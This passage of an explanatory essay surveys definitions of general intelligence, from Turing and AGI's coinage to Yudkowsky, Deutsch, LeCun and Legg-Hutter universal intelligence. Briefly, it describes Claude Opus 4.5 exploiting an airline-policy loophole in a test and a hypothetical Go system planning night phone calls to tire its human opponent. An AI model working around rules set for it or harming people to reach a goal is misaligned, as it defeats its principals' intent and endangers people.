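# Defining general intelligence: breadth, inventiveness and the vagueness of capability targets

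## What is general intelligence, and where does the term AGI come from?

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones nobody prepared the learner for. Humans are the usual example. Someone who grew up herding goats can learn to drive a lorry, read a contract or play chess, all with the same brain. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence. Several companies say they intend to build one, and Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that existing systems already qualify. Yet Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) observe in *Unsocial Intelligence* that there is no agreed definition. Researchers disagree about what such a machine must be able to do, how well it must do it, and whom it should be compared with.

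### Narrow and general systems

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any person but can only do arithmetic. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was also a narrow system. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that its designers could not have applied it to another kind of problem without substantial reprogramming. They say the same of Watson, the IBM program that defeated two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Using Watson's technology for insurance or call-centre work would have required new programming and people to score data by hand. They compare this to a human needing brain surgery before each new kind of task.

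A system can have many narrow skills without being generally intelligent. *What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which engineers combine the best narrow programs of the day. The resulting "Kludge AI" is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. That profile also fits most people, who are far above average at a few things and poor at nearly everything else. But the kludge would lack the ability to take on a fairly arbitrary new problem, or to apply what it had learned in one domain to another.

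Adams and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in testing. Any long list of tasks could be handled by what they call a "big switch statement", a program that identifies each task and runs a matching specialist program. They acknowledge that some people think human intelligence works much like this. Their partial remedy is to choose tasks that involve learning, so that even the specialist programs would have to learn a great deal. However, a large enough kludge of parts that learn might still be hard to distinguish from a general system.

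### Breadth, depth and inventiveness

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can handle, and depth is how well it performs each kind. Deep Blue had enormous depth and almost no breadth. Early versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, were the reverse. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of AGI on their scale. *AGI*, a 2025 overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains that the label means a system can work across a broad range of domains but performs below the median skilled human in most of them.

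Inventiveness is the capacity to produce new and workable ideas, tools or explanations that the system was not given. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a small example. In a customer-service test, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. It used a loophole in the policy to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test scored this as a failure.

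Inventiveness and breadth don't always occur together. A program that searches only for new chess openings might be inventive within chess but useless outside it. A clerk who can carry out fifty procedures from a manual has breadth, but may never have added a procedure to it. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that cognitive abilities can even interfere with each other. The rapid change in young children's minds helps them learn fast and make new connections easily, but also makes them bad at long-term planning.

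### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most current arguments about AGI concern large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains that such a model can only generate text on its own. To book a flight or repair a program, it needs software that passes its requests to outside tools, returns the results and records earlier steps. A model that works towards a goal in this way, over many steps, is an agent.

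A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of real problem reports from popular Python projects. The AI system must repair the code, and a repair counts only if the tests that used to fail now pass and nothing else breaks. According to Anthropic, scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in one year.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls its memory, its tools and the number of attempts. (Anthropic separates the agent's own harness from the one that runs and grades the test, but here the word covers both.) The test result therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Even the number of attempts alone can change it. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance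 that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The second figure may be enough for a programmer who needs only one working solution, but the first matters for an airline's customers, who need the right answer every time.

### From Turing's game to the term AGI

The habit of replacing a definition of intelligence with a test goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing reasoned that if ordinary usage settled what "machine" and "think" mean, an opinion poll could settle the answer, which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether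 the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Turing's imitation game gave researchers something to observe without requiring them to agree on what thinking is, but success in the game might not track what people cared about. Later versions have judges decide which of their conversation partners is human. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that the traditional Turing test cannot reliably detect AGI and proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" instead.

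Chess is a similar case. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". MIRI quotes this passage as a warning against confidence in any one test. Newell's group also cautioned that there might be a very effective trick that differed from human thought as the wheel differs from the leg, and Deep Blue turned out to be much closer to such a trick than to human thought.

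The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, was worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an arms race. He used the term for AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to learn general knowledge, draw conclusions from it, and do the work of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He added that they need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in running a mine, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

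The term did not catch on until other people reinvented it. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel says he dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

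An alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel objects that its opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insults the builders of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "AGI" was also attractive because it recalled the g factor, the common statistical factor behind positively correlated scores on different mental tests.

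Researchers adopted the new term AGI partly in protest at the direction of their field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to those who thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, such as games, and had lost sight of the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the term pejorative. She thought it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the supposedly trivial work on games later helped advance the whole field.

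Gopnik says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and no single kind of intelligence can do everything. Goertzel had already granted much of this. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, but that some can still be more general than others. Gopnik's argument seems decisive against the idea of one all-purpose faculty, but it is weaker against generality as a matter of degree, which is all that most definitions of AGI need. Those definitions must still specify how general a system has to be, because the word "general" doesn't set a threshold.

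### Coffee, college and paid work

Researchers who wanted a clear way to tell when general intelligence had been achieved proposed practical tests. The coffee test is based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2007 that he did not expect a robot ever to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this into a procedure in which a robot knocks at the door of a stranger who has no special knowledge of AI, explains itself, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. The robot may ask questions but may not have physical help. They estimate that most ten-year-olds could do this after a week's practice in different homes.

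Goertzel's robot student test is more demanding, since it requires a robot to enrol at a human university, take classes the same way as the other students and earn its degree.

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. In the passage that appears in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he suggests measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He argued for building systems that people could teach, as they teach one another, rather than a separate machine for each job. MIRI favoured his test but acknowledged that it was unfair, since probably no single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of occupations. Many unusually able people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and a machine that learned fast enough could do the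 training in far less time, so on that reading the exams indirectly test the capacity to learn.

The best-known corporate definition is also based on paid work. The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the systems must do better than people, not just acceptably, but looser because "most" leaves out a good deal of work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that choosing economic value as the measure is a judgement about which human activities matter, and that it treats other kinds of work as less valuable. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, instead describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy.

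Definitions of AGI have also tended to leave out physical abilities. Mitchell says that as robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A machine could meet such a definition and still fail the coffee test, which requires hands and eyes.

Most definitions now in use are based on either human invention or breadth of competence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, starts from what humans can learn and invent that other animals cannot. Nilsson's fraction of jobs, OpenAI's Charter and a more recent AGI score built from the categories of human mental testing are all based on breadth. The two kinds of definition can classify the same machine differently. A system that did nine-tenths of today's jobs competently, using methods people had already worked out, would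 come close to meeting a breadth definition, but that would not show whether it could have devised any of those methods itself.

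## What does it mean to define general intelligence by what humans can invent?

Yudkowsky's definition of general intelligence begins with bees and beavers, which build hives and dams largely by instinct. A human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside, though evolution gave humans no instinct for building either. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky adds that people can drive cars and do algebra. Their distant ancestors encountered neither, and evolution has had too little time since then to produce a special talent for them.

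Yudkowsky infers a common cause from these examples. Humans do better than chimpanzees in a huge number of domains, even though the two species share about 95% of their DNA and a human brain is only about three times as large. Natural selection can't have prepared people for each domain separately, because many of the domains didn't exist yet. So human brains must have something that helps with all of them and that chimpanzee brains lack, or have much less of. He calls this general intelligence. An AGI would be a machine with the same property, able to learn a great variety of domains, including ones it "had no inkling of when it was switched on".

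Yudkowsky argues that seemingly unrelated tasks, such as sailing a ship and forging an anvil, draw on a shared capability. Both involve long sequences of planned actions and constant correction of the body's movements. If they shared no mental work at all, it would be a strange coincidence that one species of primate was best at both. The shared part could be a bundle of new mental procedures, improvements to old ones and a larger brain, rather than a single faculty of the kind that Gopnik rejects.

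### What Yudkowsky leaves open

Yudkowsky wants to point at a fact that needs explaining, without naming a mechanism. An early aircraft designer could likewise point at birds without knowing how they stayed up. That designer would have learned little about flight from ranking pigeons by speed, and for the same reason Yudkowsky sets aside the g factor, which describes differences between people.

Yudkowsky also sets no human-level threshold. Besides whatever makes them general, humans have specialised abilities for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A machine might have the generality without these abilities, and so be weaker than a person overall but still able to learn a very wide range of things. He therefore warns against treating "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish them.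 If AI is unlike human intelligence, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and those failures alone won't show that a system lacks general intelligence. A high IQ score won't establish broad abilities either.

Yudkowsky also doesn't claim that humans are perfectly general. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier problem. There are also problems that no general mind can solve. A secure hash function turns a text into a short code from which nobody can recover the text. Suppose someone picks a long random string, computes its hash, and writes a program that only prints the string. The program outputs the string behind that hash, which no intelligence could do without looking inside the program. Humans fail at this task as badly as chimpanzees do, but they are still far more general than chimpanzees.

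This makes the definition hard to refute but also hard to apply. "The same property" doesn't specify how many new domains a machine must learn, how different they must be from its training, or how long it may take. The definition distinguishes a person from a beaver, and a general learner from Deep Blue, but it doesn't settle whether a system that learns some new domains readily and others badly is generally intelligent. The examples also mix learning with invention. Nearly everyone who drives or does algebra learned it from somebody else, whereas the honeycomb dam is an invention.

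### Planning across domains

Yudkowsky's version is more specific. In it, a general intelligence learns to model many domains and makes plans with steps in several of them. His counterexample is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo planned by choosing moves that led towards a winning position, but it could consider only legal Go moves. It could not have telephoned Lee in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day.

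A more general system with the same goal might work out that a human is choosing the opposing moves, that tired humans play badly, that people wake up to answer the telephone, and that some internet services can place calls. It could then plan to disturb its opponent's sleep with phone calls, but it needs all of these facts to do so. This version of Yudkowsky's definition requires more than the first, because a machine that learned a great deal but never planned anything would not meet it.

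People who accept all this can still disagree about how closely related two abilities are. Yudkowsky illustrates the extremes with two deliberately absurd positions. In the first, someone proposes to build an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving either takes the same skills, so the designers would have to add a feature to stop the system from driving red cars. In the second, someone insists that no program could play tic-tac-toe unless its method was general enough to do anything a human can. That is plainly false, and even superhuman Go turned out not to require general intelligence.

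Real disputes fall somewhere in between. How far a system that writes good software is from one that does original biology depends on how much mental work the two jobs share, and we can't settle that in advance from the definition. This also matters for safety, because some proposals depend on giving a system one ability while withholding another.

### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restate the idea in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive far deeper than any unaided human. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed, though their brains evolved in ancestors who neither flew nor explored the deep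 sea.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Goertzel, treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could not even play checkers. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo went on to break records in chess, and they say it also excelled at Atari video games. It was more general than Deep Blue, but it still couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

But they offer no scale for measuring generality. They describe a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but concede that they can't quantify environments or challenges in a way that would make this a formal definition. They write that no mature formal theory of generality exists yet. They mention Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 formula only in a note, as a definition of universal intelligence, which humans don't have.

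Instead of offering a scale, they advise asking how much something learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual trips, but Beth can drive to places she has never been, find a way round rush-hour traffic, or even help design the streets of another town.

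An observer who watched only the trips to the hardware store would rate Alice at least as highly as Beth. To tell them apart, the observer has to send them somewhere new, and so has to know which routes Alice has already memorised. It is difficult to establish what a language model trained on vast amounts of text has already memorised.

### Deutsch on new explanations

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who helped found the theory of quantum computing, draws a sharper line between people, among whom he includes AGIs, and everything else. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon (abridged version in Oxford Martin School, 2012), he argues that only people can create new explanations, such as why apples fall. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that they do this by conjecture and criticism, which means guessing at an explanation, looking for what is wrong with it and guessing again.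 Apes can pick up useful behaviours from each other without ever understanding their purpose. From this Deutsch concludes that apes don't have even a hint of general intelligence, whereas Yudkowsky would say that they have less of it than people do.

Deutsch also argues that a programmer cannot specify in advance which new explanations a program should produce, in a passage of the full essay quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. A programmer who wants a program to convert temperatures can state beforehand which outputs are correct. But if the programmer wants new explanations of dark matter and lists acceptable ones, a program that later prints one of them has produced nothing new, because the programmer had to think of that explanation first.

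One participant in the discussion objected that creativity is "just search", because a program could generate hypotheses and check them against existing data. Another replied that this was correct but as unhelpful as saying that dark matter is "just physics", because nobody yet had a good way to search through concepts. Deutsch seems to be right that a list of answers can't test for new explanations. But another kind of test might, because people can often check an explanation that they would never have thought of themselves. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch has since agreed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a future model would provide convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved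 it.

The condition about picking the problem reflects Deutsch's argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that an AGI must be able to choose its own goals. A chess program only looks for a win. An AGI could learn to win too, but it could also refuse to play, aim for the most interesting position instead, or invent a different game. This requirement makes Deutsch's definition much narrower than Yudkowsky's. A machine that learned every human profession on request without ever choosing a problem for itself might satisfy Yudkowsky's definition, but it would fail Deutsch's.

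Deutsch argues that researchers might lack only a single idea. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he reasons that the information responsible must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a flaw in this argument. If intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, the fourth explains why humans are more intelligent, but it would be useless alone, and a machine would need all four. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's argument, because comparing humans with chimpanzees can show what evolution added but not how much was already there.

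### Inventions as the work of a culture

The comparison also assumes that inventions come from individual brains. But Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that human brilliance comes from people sharing information in communities and over generations, not from innate brainpower. Inventors mostly recombine ideas that are already circulating. That would explain why several people often invent the same thing independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection.

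They also describe a study by Winkler and colleagues of American patents between 1880 and 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was larger where the population was more diverse. Among people with the same surname, a rough sign of similar family background, those in more diverse counties also patented more. Talented people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also looked at immigration that depended on accidents, such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

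In an earlier paper, *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a person in a society to a neuron in a brain. No one alive could recreate the modern world in a lifetime, and big-brained explorers have often failed to survive in places where they lacked the necessary know-how. Chimpanzees outperform people on some laboratory tests. Collins (2016), reviewing Henrich's book in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, notes that a trained chimpanzee is often better than a human at recalling the order of ten digits flashed briefly on a screen.

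Prehistory poses a problem for any definition based on achievements. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another forum discussion, one participant points out that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago. Deutsch also describes hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis, which he attributes to early cultures training their members not to innovate, rather than to inadequate brains. Whatever the cause, an observer who judged people by their inventions 50,000 years ago could have badly underestimated their abilities.

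Yudkowsky had already answered a version of the cultural objection in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, and that children who grow up without human culture never develop it. Yudkowsky compared this to sight. The brain's visual areas develop badly in a child who sees no light, but that doesn't mean the light contained the ability to see. Children have always grown up around other people, so human brains could evolve to rely on having others around.

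He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go from scratch by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything human players had worked out and handed down. He argued that human civilisation must have taught itself in a somewhat similar way, since it had no outside teacher. And Garry Kasparov won a single game of chess against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated their moves in an online forum.

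The Kasparov game is weak evidence that an individual can do without a culture, because Kasparov had himself learned from generations of earlier players. It suggests only that crowds can be inefficient. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because it learned without human games. However, every game of Go ends with a clear winner, so the program got clear feedback on its play. Someone trying to invent a better boat or a new crop gets slower and less clear feedback. Yudkowsky sees no sharp boundary between these cases, only increasingly general classes of problem, though he allows that somebody might find a counterargument.

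Deutsch replies instead that imitation already requires creativity. Someone watching a neighbour make a fire sees them cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling. To copy this, the watcher has to guess what the neighbour is trying to do and how each action helps. If he is right, culture can't replace the ability to create explanations, because nobody could acquire a complex culture without that ability.

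Muthukrishna and Henrich, on the contrary, think people can benefit from a technique without understanding how or why it works. They think overimitation, the tendency to copy even steps that serve no purpose, helped culture accumulate. Both descriptions could fit a learner who understands that the aim is to make fire but doesn't know why the groove matters. Muthukrishna and Henrich also give individual ability some role. In their computer simulation, a species was more likely to start accumulating culture if its ancestors were already good at learning on their own.

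The cultural objection therefore leaves a difference between humans and chimpanzees but changes what it consists of. If Henrich and Muthukrishna are right, the difference is mainly an ability to learn from others, and a lone human is much less inventive than the honeycomb dam suggests. The objection also makes it unclear what a machine should be compared with. A participant in the forum discussion complained that people confuse being as intelligent as a modern educated human with being as intelligent as humanity, or as a *Homo sapiens* chosen at random from history. A machine could reach one of these levels while falling far short of another.

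### Are humans general at all?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the premise that humans have general intelligence. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in which he explained that Meta, where he then worked, preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that on a podcast in December 2025 he called human generality an illusion and offered chess as proof. He said people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

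In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague consider two reasons for calling humans general: an ordinary educated person can do many different things, and humanity as a whole can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. They think both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans can do and then uses humans as the model of it. In their view, evolution fitted people to a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, which is why people find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers.

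Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen has adapted to chess as far as a human can, yet programmers today can write a program that plays better without much difficulty. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people think otherwise because humans in general are bad at it. Another example is that some animals navigate by echolocation far better than any person could.

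Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly to LeCun's podcast remarks, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to The Decoder, Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, a limit he connected with the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no single method is best for all possible problems. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, and so could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed what was remarkable about chess, which is that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747.

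Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the Turing machine comparison is irrelevant. Even if it holds, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that humans feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

That is true of all possible problems, but general intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense doesn't require solving them all. His MIRI reply to Chollet includes a simple example of how one learner can be more general than another. Suppose the task is to predict the flips of a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and adjusts. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

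$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

So after four heads and no tails, the probability of heads is 5/6. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule will do about as well as the fixed rule after a couple of hundred flips. It also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, which the fixed rule doesn't. A person is more general still. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one third for heads, while a person soon predicts every flip.

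None of these methods beats guessing if the flips are truly random. But the real world is full of patterns, and some learners can find more of them than others. Yudkowsky makes the same point by noting that humans, unlike octopuses, could walk on the Moon because their problem-solving carried over from an atmosphere to a vacuum.

The Carlsen example shows only that human skill at chess has a limit and that machines can go well beyond it. It doesn't show that human breadth is an illusion, since the program that beats Carlsen can't learn to drive or read a contract. It also doesn't answer Hassabis's point that humans invented the game.

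### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a better target. They say a definition should be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they find that popular definitions of AGI fail at least one of these conditions. In their view, the wording of OpenAI's Charter fails two. They consider it inconsistent because economically valuable work is only a subset of all tasks, so a system that does it isn't general. They also consider it impossible to assess, because evaluators would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks.

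One objection is that much of this dispute is only about the word "general". They reply that words matter when they name the goal of an entire field. They also argue that the belief in human generality has led researchers to aim at imitating people, and they consider that goal far too limited.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a substitute. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited resources does better when it concentrates them. For example, they would use separate AIs for folding proteins and laundry.

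Despite disagreement over terms, SAI has much in common with Yudkowsky's definition, since both are about learning rather than existing knowledge. LeCun's own remarks come even closer to that definition. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026), he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that describes intelligence as "what you do when you don't know".

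SAI also keeps more of the idea of generality than its name suggests. A system that could learn to beat humans at every human task would have great breadth, more than OpenAI's Charter requires. Evaluators who measure the speed of learning also still have to choose tasks. If one system learned protein folding in a day and laundry in a year, and another did the reverse, an evaluator would have to decide how much each task counts to say which was closer to SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues require tasks outside the human range to have utility, but they don't define utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards and leave the choice to others.

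## Can generality be written as a formula?

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence" to Goertzel, later helped write a mathematical definition of machine intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed experts' descriptions of human intelligence into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of that idea mathematically. The breadth of their definition extends to every environment that a computer could simulate.

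### Universal intelligence

In this setup, an agent is anything that receives information and acts on it, and an environment is any game, puzzle or other problem that responds to the agent's actions. After each action the agent gets an observation and a reward. In one example, somebody tosses two coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a good player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. The setup uses rewards instead of instructions because a dog or a simple program can't understand instructions.

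The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's total reward in μ, averaged over chance events. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum is over every environment in E, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

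The factor with the 2 in it is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of program halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, examiners might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Examiners who mark 58 wrong are testing, usually implicitly, whether people use Occam's razor.

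Intelligent behaviour in this sense can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes. But if the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that note, a less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore average over all environments, so that an agent with good assumptions gains overall even though it loses in some.

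Deep Blue gets a very low score under this formula. It plays chess extremely well, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little in other environments. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, so AIXI can't be built. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would score, and they suspected that some learning programs might do about as well, because so much of the human brain is devoted to processing input from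 human senses.

The formula has no threshold for AGI, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats as an advantage. The paper uses the score as a hypothetical continuum with AIXI at the far end, so AGI and superintelligence can be rough regions on it. But a continuum is useful only if people can agree on the order of the agents along it.

### Dependence on the reference machine

Take a world with only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.5 in each. The specialist scores 1/2, or 0.5. The generalist scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or 0.4375, and so comes second. Now suppose that the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits instead:

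| Agent | Rewards | Score if K = 1, 2, 3 | Score if K = 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Neither agent has changed, but their order has reversed.

The lengths can change in this way because a program's length depends on the programming language. A language could have a single command for "set up a game of chess", which would make chess one of the simplest environments in that language. The formula therefore assumes a fixed reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer used to measure all programs.

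Any such machine can imitate any other by first running an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Switching machines therefore changes K by at most a constant, which, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes, is as large as the interpreter. For a file of a billion bits, an interpreter of a few hundred bits hardly matters. In the formula for Υ, though, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 10 bits can change the weight about a thousandfold. Short programs also have the largest weights, and the constant is large relative to their length. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

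*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can perform without such a restriction. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing, the paper constructs a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but after the first departure the reward is zero forever. An AIXI that uses this machine considers the penalty likely, so it follows the policy unless the policy's expected future reward is already very low. Because it doesn't depart from the policy, it never learns that the penalty isn't real. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

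An AIXI with a badly chosen reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary one. A suitably chosen reference machine for the measure can also make an unchanged AIXI score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. For any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

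The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but there is no definition of "natural" that would rule them out. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still treats the problem as open, and adds that any suitable class of machines must not let people assign arbitrary weights.

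*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how AIXI's behaviour could be remedied by making it explore more. An agent that sometimes departs from the policy will discover that the threat is empty. This doesn't fix the measure, however, because the score still depends on which reference machine sets the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. On that view, even a perfectly natural reference machine wouldn't make the score authoritative.

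### From the formula to a test

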